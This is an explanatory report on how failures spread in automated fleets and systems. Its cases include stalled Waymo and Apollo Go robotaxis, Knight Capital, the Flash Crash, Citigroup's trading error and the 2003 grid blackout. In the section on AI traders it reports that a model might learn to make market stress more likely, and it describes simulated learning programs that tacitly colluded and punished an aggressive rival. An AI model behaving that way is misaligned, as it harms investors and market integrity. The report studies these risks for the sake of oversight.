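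The total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and human drivers' behaviour. Waymo also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, most of the crossings would have involved no long stop. The cars' average performance was fairly good, but the average is a poor measure of what happened on the worst-affected streets. The count also does not distinguish two-minute stops from hour-long ones. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

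### Effects on emergency services

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 pm and asked the company to move the car. At 5:55 pm, they called again to ask when a Waymo crew would come. The city's filing doesn't report what happened to the patient.

At the second fire, the first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car fully blocked the street for another crew. The city had sent robotaxi companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher who phoned Waymo about the car at 5:43 pm was still on hold ten minutes later.

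Over about five hours, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline was another place where many separate problems had to wait for a limited number of people. Each call also occupied a dispatcher on an evening when emergency calls were about 40% above average, the large majority of them unrelated to robotaxis.

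The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many others because its staff were busy with emergencies. It also says it often cannot separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout, which would have snarled traffic anyway.

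Nobody has reported that a Waymo car seriously injured anyone that evening. But the stalled cars slowed emergency crews, which could have contributed to a death somewhere else.

### Koopman's reading and Waymo's

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

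Waymo describes the outage as a novel challenge. In its first account, the company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small and was now adjusting them to its current scale. It argued to the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address.

These accounts agree on the mechanism but not on whether Waymo should have anticipated it. Koopman has the better case, because blackouts are foreseeable in a city that expects earthquakes. There had also been a warning about the hotline. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response, according to the city, and the company acted only after a text message from the mayor.

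It's less clear how much an earlier suspension would have helped. The largest number of reports came after Waymo suspended service, although some may have been about cars that had been stuck for a while. A suspension stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to cross dark intersections to reach a depot or a parking space. To avoid most of the congestion, Waymo would probably have had to clear the area in the early afternoon, when its cars could still handle the conditions.

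Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo's director of product management said at the March hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at each dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Waymo responded to the overload of human approval by letting its cars decide more by themselves. That seems reasonable if the cars cross dark signals safely without help. But they now depend on messages about a whole region, and one mistaken message could affect every car there. Staff presumably also caught some of the cars' errors of judgement when answering confirmation requests, but Waymo has not published how often they told a car to wait.

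### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads across Wuhan, a city of more than ten million people in central China. The police began receiving reports at about 8:57 pm. Early the next morning, they announced that a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system failure", that all the passengers had got out safely and that nobody had reported an injury (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*).

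Most of the other details come from the press. The Standard reported that a traffic officer gave the usual figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet. The figure does not come from the official statement. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. The Next Web (2026) described cars stranded in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), adds that several vehicles ran into the back of stopped robotaxis, and that passengers got no effective help from the emergency button or the phone on the rear screen.

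According to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, Wuhan had over 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars, although other reports mention only hundreds. The failure therefore probably affected only part of the fleet. No one has publicly explained why some cars stopped while others didn't.

The cause is also unclear. According to EVMagz, Apollo Go's customer service blamed network abnormalities, and unnamed industry insiders described the stop as a built-in safety response. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a fault in either the cloud connection or the software had triggered a "safe stop". In July, the ifeng commentary stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and then stopped where they were. Later that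 month, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause.

Each possible cause calls for a different remedy. If the cars lost their connection, they need a better way to cope without it. If Baidu sent out faulty software, it should have tried the new version on a few cars first. If one server failed, separate servers for different groups of cars might have limited the damage. Without a published cause, other operators can't tell which of these weaknesses they share.

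### When stopping is the hazard

When a self-driving car cannot safely continue, it enters what engineers call a minimal-risk condition, which is usually a stop. This makes sense for a single car, because a car that doesn't understand its surroundings is safer standing still than moving. Other drivers may have to go around it until someone comes to move it.

The same response works badly when many cars use it at once. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews, and each takes half an hour to clear a car. If one car stops, it blocks a lane for half an hour. If 100 cars stop together, the crews need five hours to clear them all, and the average car blocks a lane for two and three-quarter hours. A hundred times as many cars therefore block lanes for 550 times as long in total. This ignores traffic jams, which would also slow the crews down.

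Operators usually end a failure by halting the system, which works for a trading program. But halting every robotaxi in place can itself be the failure, so a fleet operator needs another safe state that it can reach quickly, such as having every car parked off the road.

Smith has argued for several years that the definition of the minimal-risk condition should include a minimum standard. He suggests that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 of the SAE scale instead of Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help when a human driver wouldn't pause there. Such a standard would keep more stopped cars out of traffic lanes, but it wouldn't limit how many cars one fault can stop.

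The right response also depends on what has failed. A car that has lost its connection but still has working sensors can probably drive to a parking space by itself, whereas one with a faulty sensor may need to stop at once. Driving on risks a collision, which is more severe than a blocked lane but affects a smaller area. An operator that considers each car in isolation will tend to stop cars immediately too often, because it ignores the combined harm when many cars stop together.

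### China's rules

In April 2026, Chinese authorities responded to the Wuhan outage by suspending new licences for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities. The freeze also applied to Baidu's rivals, although Pony AI and WeRide said their services were running normally. Baidu's operations in Wuhan stopped altogether while local authorities investigated.

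The regulators finished a review of the industry in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, residents of Wuhan have posted videos of Apollo Go cars back on the roads, some with safety drivers. The freeze was in effect a temporary limit on fleet size, but it ended without any public account of what had gone wrong.

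China's main permanent rule is a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026. It requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The government issued the standard on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) described a draft in February, before the Wuhan stoppage, so the standard wasn't simply a response to that failure. A Baidu subsidiary helped write it, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

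Two of its provisions are directly relevant to mass stops. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, told the state news agency Xinhua that a Level 4 car that cannot continue should aim to move to a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). According to the ifeng commentary, the version the drafters completed in June requires a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with its onboard systems. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance but gives no details.

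If the cars in Wuhan did stop because they lost their connection, these requirements address the right problem, since they would have obliged Baidu to design cars that leave the traffic lane without help from the cloud. Cars won't always be able to do this, because an elevated ring road may have nowhere safe to stop for several kilometres. Both requirements apply to individual cars, so a fleet in which every car complies could still stop together, although it should do less harm.

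Some local rules come closer to limiting the fleet. Shanghai's new measures for testing and demonstrating driverless vehicles took effect on 30 October 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, they require one remote safety officer for each car or, with special approval, one for every three. The operator must also send staff to a stuck car within 15 minutes. The city of Jiangmen requires at least one officer for every three vehicles.

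A staffing ratio lets a fleet grow to any size, but only as fast as the company adds remote officers. If all 829 Waymo cars had been on the road at once, a ratio of one to three would have required 277 officers. With each officer looking after a fixed group of three, no car would have had more than two others ahead of it in the queue. But the company would save much less on labour, and those savings are a large part of the commercial case for robotaxis. Remote officers also can't help cars that have lost their connection, so the ratio might have prevented the backlog in San Francisco but done little in Wuhan.

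Several Chinese rules require companies to expand in stages. A consultation draft of the Shanghai measures, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）* by 上海市经济和信息化委员会, varies oversight with the level of automation, the risk of the roads and the stage of the rollout. In Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, companies must pass successive testing and demonstration thresholds. These stages mainly test whether a company's cars drive well enough to proceed. Good driving by a small fleet is weak evidence about mass stops, because a remote centre that copes easily with 50 cars may be overwhelmed by 800.

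### California's rules

Two agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where driverless cars can operate safely, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. On 14 August 2026, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, along with a new type of vehicle.

San Diego's public transport agency had protested that Waymo cars might block its buses and trams, and cited the blackout as an example. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff rejected the protest because they had authority to decide only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. The DMV was responsible for the cars' safe operation, and broader policy belonged in a separate CPUC proceeding to write new rules.

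But the DMV had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout, and the CPUC's staff did not consider how another blackout might affect traffic in the new areas. They did ask Waymo in May for more information about how it protects riders during major disruptions, and accepted its description of its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders.

The CPUC's approval doesn't limit the number of cars. It mentions that a company needs the DMV's permission before expanding to a new area, but it mentions no such requirement for adding cars to an existing one. But the DMV has restricted a fleet's size before. In August 2023, while investigating several incidents in San Francisco, it asked the robotaxi company Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

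San Francisco has asked the CPUC and the DMV to require each company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and update it whenever the fleet or its service area expands. Companies would also have to test their plans in exercises with the city on request, and give local authorities data on the number, duration and location of stoppages. Waymo voluntarily released its figures for December but generally treats such data as confidential.

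The city's proposal ties a company's duties to how far a failure could spread, without reducing what each car may decide alone. Its weakness is that a plan can look adequate on paper and still fail when hundreds of cars need help at once. An exercise could reveal this if it sent the remote staff and the hotline as many simultaneous requests as a real blackout would. The proceeding that will consider these rules was still open when the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion in August.

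## Trading algorithms: Knight Capital in 2012 and the Flash Crash of 2010

A trading program that stops sending orders rarely harms anyone, unlike a stalled robotaxi, which can block an ambulance. So the damage from a faulty trading program depends mainly on how much it trades before someone or something stops it. In August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned for 45 minutes and almost destroyed the firm, while most of the market kept trading. In May 2010, share prices across the United States collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, although nobody has identified a program that malfunctioned.

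### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, investigated the 2012 failure, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers.

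Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start, and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on servers that had the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

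Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. This is a standard precaution against common-cause failures, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth kept sending child orders.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. That is nearly 19,000 trades for each order, and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

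Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, presumably because undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a sudden fault. But those servers still contained Power Peg, so further orders activated it there too, and the fault spread from one server to all eight.

### The warnings at Knight

The first warnings came an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

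When trading began at 9:30 am, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Such a control could have stopped the orders almost immediately, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

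Knight formally had human supervision, since people were watching the system and could have disconnected it. But they had poor information and no written guidance on when to disconnect it, and they looked for the fault while the system kept trading.

Knight could have known better, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. In October 2011, it also lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk kept using data from a weekend test after real trading resumed. Knight corrected that system but didn't check whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for responding to such incidents too narrowly.

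### What each minute cost

Knight lost an average of $10.2 million a minute. If it had lost money at that rate throughout, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $409 million, and stopping after fifteen about $307 million.

They were probably not even, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it. As it bought more of a stock, it had to pay more for each additional share. If the price rises in proportion to the amount bought and then falls back when the buyer sells, doubling the position quadruples the loss, because the buyer has overpaid by twice as much per share on twice as many shares. The table compares the two assumptions, with Knight trading at a constant rate in both.

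| Time to stop | Loss if it grows evenly | Loss if it grows with the square of the position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

Large trades usually move prices by less than this proportional rule implies, so the true figure may lie between the columns. But removing the new code from the other servers would have made the later minutes costlier. Both effects suggest that a quick stop would have saved more than the simple average implies.

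### Who paid for Knight's error

Knight bore most of the damage. A group of investors rescued it with $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following July. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what Knight had lost.

Other traders did feel the effects. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some people got better prices than they otherwise would have and others got worse ones, and much of Knight's loss was a gain for whoever traded with it. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight could not recover most of the money.

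If Knight had collapsed before paying for its trades, its trading partners could have lost money too, through the kind of links that DebtRank measures. But although the error was very fast and Knight handled a tenth of the market, the damage fell mostly on Knight itself.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was then worth a little over $50,000. The most detailed official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

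At 2:32 pm, when prices had already been volatile that day, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shareholdings. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

Trading volume was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, who hold positions only briefly, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined 16 such accounts in *The Flash Crash* (2010), using confidential records of every E-mini trade. In about 14 seconds near the bottom of the crash, these accounts traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200.

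A program that looked only at volume could not have distinguished traders passing the same contracts back and forth from a crowd of new buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If back-and-forth trading then raises volume to 80,000 a minute, the program sells 7,200, even though nobody new wants to hold any. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

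The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, and other investors were selling too. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that accounts building up short positions sold a net total of about 84,000 contracts, while accounts building up long positions bought only about 50,000. Traders with various short-term strategies bought most of the difference, but only at lower prices.

At 2:45:28 pm, the remaining buy orders in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount available that morning. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes.

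The fall spread to the stock exchanges through arbitrage, in which traders buy something where it is cheap and sell a near-equivalent where it is expensive. As the E-mini fell, arbitrageurs bought it and sold shares, or funds that held the same shares. Arbitrage is useful on most days because it keeps prices in the two markets in line, but that afternoon it spread the selling from one to the other.

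### Five seconds

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), a financial training organisation, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. By 3:08 pm it was almost back to where it had started.

Five seconds is too short for most people to understand a crash and decide what to do, so the new buy orders probably came mostly from programs, which could now respond to a fixed price instead of a falling one. The pause interrupted a feedback loop in which each sale lowered the price and encouraged others to sell before it fell further.

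However, the pause applied only to the futures. Many trading firms' systems had automatically stopped quoting prices for individual shares and funds, because the price movements looked abnormal and might have come from bad data. Sell orders still arrived, including "stop-loss" orders, which investors place in advance to sell if a price falls to a set level. With almost no buyers left, some of these orders went through at absurd prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

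The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. About 70% of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, according to IFM, although many of these funds held shares that had fallen far less than the funds themselves.

Trades are unusual in that an exchange can undo them, but this is a crude remedy. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15.60, a 61% drop, had the sale cancelled, while one who sold at $16.40, a 59% drop, had to accept the loss. Cancellation can also hurt someone who bought at the low price and has already resold the shares, because they then owe shares they no longer have.

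### The dispute over the cause

The official report didn't name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. CNN Money (2010) reported the company's reply that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market. But the regulators found that the seller's program produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year.

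The company still has a point, because its program was not the only large source of selling. The program sold 35,000 contracts during the fall, about 37% of the 94,000 sold by all the accounts that were building up short positions. But the crash might have been much smaller without it.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, made it worse but did not cause it. They compared second-by-second trading on 6 May with trading on the three previous days and found that high-frequency traders cut their holdings at the same average rate, about 0.5% a second. In a separate test, they found that the traders' response to prices barely changed during the fall.

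High-frequency traders' normal behaviour was enough to do harm. When few orders remained at the best available price, they often took the last of them and moved the price to the next level. On the three calmer days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of the buying that filled waiting sell orders, but 58% of such buying in the last 100 contracts before a price rise. In a calm market, this only makes a small price change happen a few milliseconds sooner. When the market is under stress, it makes trading riskier for slower firms that quote prices throughout the day. Those firms then hold smaller positions or withdraw, which leaves fewer buyers when more selling comes.

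The case that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash is fairly strong, because their behaviour hardly changed. The claim that they make markets more fragile is less certain. The CFTC cut off academic access to the data after Kirilenko and colleagues produced their first results, so they could not directly measure the costs imposed on slower firms, and other researchers can't check the findings. The official report doesn't independently confirm the paper, because its account of the trigger relied partly on the paper's early analysis.

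In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, and alleged that he had contributed to the Flash Crash. They accused him of placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make other traders think prices would fall. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to this practice, called spoofing. His orders may have contributed to the shortage of buyers, but he had used the same technique on many other days without a crash.

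These explanations are mostly compatible. A large sale was more dangerous in a market with few buyers, and fast reselling kept the program from detecting the shortage of buyers. The share of blame matters less for containment than it does in court, because another large seller could have set off a similar fall under the same conditions.

### A crash without a malfunction

Every program in the official account may have done what its developers intended. The fund's program sold 9% of trading volume, high-frequency programs got rid of positions, and arbitrage programs kept prices in two markets close together. Stop-loss orders sold once prices reached the chosen trigger, and firms' safety systems stopped quoting when prices looked wrong. The fund's program did not malfunction, but it was badly designed for such a market because it had no minimum price, which would have halted its selling.

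A regulator that had tested each program by itself could therefore have approved them all. The danger came from their interaction, as in Perrow's normal accidents. Each program changed the prices and volumes that the others used as inputs, faster than anyone could interpret the changes.

This makes reach hard to assign to a single system. The fund's program had permission only to sell $4.1 billion of contracts, so it could not place an order in any of the more than 300 securities that later traded at extreme prices. An auditor who measured its reach by its permissions would have missed most of the people affected.

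### Controls at four boundaries

Regulators now require containment around a firm's orders, its programs, each share and the whole market.

A broker's pre-trade limits are the innermost boundary on a trading failure. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous or duplicated. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule already applied to Knight in 2012, and Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under it.

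A limit contains only the faults that occur before the point where it is applied. Knight applied its checks on customer orders before the orders reached SMARS, so they couldn't catch the extra orders that SMARS created. The SEC found that Knight needed controls at the last point before orders left for the market, such as comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it.

Since 2018, the European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has required firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. But someone has to decide to use it, and it can't reverse trades that have already happened. Knight's orders turned into trades so fast that cancelling the ones still waiting would have achieved little unless Knight also blocked new ones.

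RTS 6 has another provision that fits Knight's failure better. Firms must limit how many times a strategy can execute, and a system that reaches the limit must disable itself until a designated person turns it back on. The program can act alone up to the limit but needs human approval to continue. This is more practical than requiring approval before each trade, since nobody can review 1,500 trades a second.

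Price bands limit how far a single share's price can move, whichever firm placed the orders. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC announced that exchanges had proposed five-minute pauses for S&P 500 stocks after severe price swings. Since 2013, the exchanges have instead used bands that move with the recent average price. Shares in most large companies can't normally trade more than 5% above or below that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

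These bands would have prevented the most absurd trades of the Flash Crash, but pauses can also cause problems, because isolating one share cuts off information that traders need to price others. On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening and the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value funds when they couldn't trade the shares inside them, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

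The broadest safeguard is a halt to trading across the whole share market. In 2010, this required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average before 2:30 pm, so a 10% fall could not have halted trading during the Flash Crash, which began at 2:32. Under the present rule, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15, but neither halt applies after 3:25 pm. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

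| Control | What it limits | Knight Capital | Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | One firm's orders | Could have stopped the orders within seconds | Probably little help, because firms could stay within their own limits |
| Kill function | One firm's programs | Could have cut the losses, if someone had used it early | Could have stopped the large seller, if the seller had recognised the danger |
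| Price bands | Trading in one share or fund | Could have paused the worst-affected stocks | Would have prevented the most extreme trades |
| Market-wide halt | All share trading | No use, because the market as a whole hardly moved | The present rule would probably have triggered a halt |

Strong limits at every trading firm suit failures like Knight's, but events like the Flash Crash would still require market-wide halts.

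A pause is most useful when buyers exist but have stepped back. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the CME's five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short for a fall caused by major news. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening in which traders submit orders before trading resumes. They prefer this to a tax on high-frequency trading because they expect those traders would pass much of the cost on to slower investors.

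### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A more recent error tested several of these controls. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units, according to The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. This created an order to sell 58 million units of a basket of 349 European stocks, worth $444 billion, or over 7,600 times the intended amount.

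Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received but 24 times what the trader had wanted to sell.

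The sales were still large enough to move prices. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%. Caproasia's *UK regulators fine Citigroup $79 million for European fat finger equity trade error* (2024) wrongly reports this as a fall in the whole European market. The error happened on a British public holiday, as Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs* notes. London's stock exchange was closed, so there were probably fewer traders than usual in the rest of Europe to absorb the sales.

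The pre-trade limits failed, because no plausible order from that desk could have been worth $189 billion. The FCA criticised Citigroup for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. A pop-up window did ask for approval, but it asked the trader who had made the mistake, and the trader could dismiss it without reading it. Feng and colleagues similarly worry that people will approve AI agents' actions by reflex.

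The algorithm sold slowly, which limited the damage. If it had tried to sell everything at once, cancelling the order a few minutes later would have made much less difference. Citigroup presumably chose a slow algorithm to get better prices, but it also gave the trader time to notice the mistake. Limiting how fast an algorithm trades can contain an error that a check on order size has missed.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a fine of £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, added £33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024), partly for a breach of the rule that firms must have effective controls on algorithmic trading. According to 11KBW (2024), this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

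The PRA found failings in Citigroup's controls that lasted from April 2018 to May 2022. The bank had therefore traded for about four years before those controls let through an order of this size.

### AI traders and herding

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading more correlated and worsen a crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns in April 2025 and added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, warned in 2025 that many firms might come to depend on a few AI suppliers.

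Those warnings described a crisis that could happen, not one that had. Herding is also older than AI, since people read the same news and copy each other. AI makes it worse only if models agree more than the people they replace, or act on their agreement faster. Kim and colleagues found correlated errors in language models, which makes greater agreement plausible, but getting the same exam questions wrong is weak evidence that models would sell the same shares.

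Some experiments suggest that language models could herd less than people. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play a classic laboratory trading game. Each player gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier players did. A player herds by ignoring the hint and following the others. The models relied on their hints more than human players had in the original experiments, although the researchers could get them to herd by telling them to maximise profit in situations where following the crowd was profitable.

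This is only mildly reassuring. In the game, every player receives separate information, whereas trading models in real markets would often read the same news and prices. If they also interpret them the same way, they can all sell at once without copying anyone. This would be a common-cause failure, which an experiment about copying isn't designed to detect.

Learning programs can also coordinate without being told to. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several programs learned by trial and error to maximise their own profits. The programs couldn't communicate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and they earned higher profits as a result. In some conditions, they learned to punish a rival that traded more aggressively. In others, they shared a bias. When an aggressive strategy did badly by chance, they tended to abandon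 it and so never learned that it was worthwhile.

That experiment concerns profits and price accuracy, not crashes, but it shows that programs with similar learning methods can behave alike even when their owners have no contact. A check for copied code or shared data would not detect this similarity. A supervisor would have to test the programs together under the same market conditions and see whether they make the same trades.

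Limits on each firm do little against herding. If 100 firms each have a model that may sell up to $50 million of futures in a few minutes, together they can sell $5 billion without any firm exceeding its limit. That is more than the $4.1 billion sale that preceded the Flash Crash, and it would take a few minutes rather than the roughly 20 that the fund's program needed. Price bands and market-wide halts would still work because they respond to falling prices rather than to any one firm's orders. But they take effect only after prices have fallen, and firms that use the same model may all resume selling when trading reopens.

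## Power grids: the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 and the rules for automatic protection

Operators can't pause a power grid while they work out what has gone wrong, as an exchange can by halting trading, because generators have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, they slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second in North America or 50 in Europe. Producing too much raises the frequency. Large deviations can damage generators, so they disconnect automatically, which makes a shortage worse.

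Power lines can also fail in a cascade. Suppose three identical lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) and are each carrying 80. If one fails, the other two immediately have to carry 120 each, and if one of those fails, the last has to carry 240. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and may touch a tree and short-circuit.

A protective relay measures current and voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the readings suggest a fault. It usually acts within a tenth of a second, which prevents fires and wrecked equipment. But a typical relay has no information about how disconnecting its line will affect the rest of the grid.

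### North America, 14 August 2003

Shortly after 4 pm on 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The trouble started in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. According to the task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the software that alerted operators to failed lines stopped working soon after 2:14 pm. Nothing indicated that it had stopped, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The server that ran the software failed at 2:41 pm. A backup server took over the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Computer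 staff restarted the equipment, but the alarms still didn't work, and the staff didn't check with the operators whether they did.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three high-voltage lines that supplied the Cleveland area sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, though none of the lines was carrying more than its rated load. Other utilities and power plants phoned FirstEnergy about strange readings, but the operators trusted their own screens and realised only at about 3:42 pm that the alarms had failed. A regional coordinator was also supposed to be monitoring the grid, but its modelling software was not working for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had fixed a problem and forgotten to switch the automatic mode back on.

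The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 pm would have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the demand eventually lost. Assuming average power use, roughly 1.2 million people would have lost power instead of 50 million. The first of the three line failures came an hour before that deadline, but for most of that hour the operators did not know they needed to cut anyone off, and the area had no automatic scheme to do it when the voltage fell.

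Even with working alarms, the operators might have hesitated to cut power. An operator who deliberately blacks out a city to prevent a larger blackout can't easily prove afterwards that the larger one would have happened.

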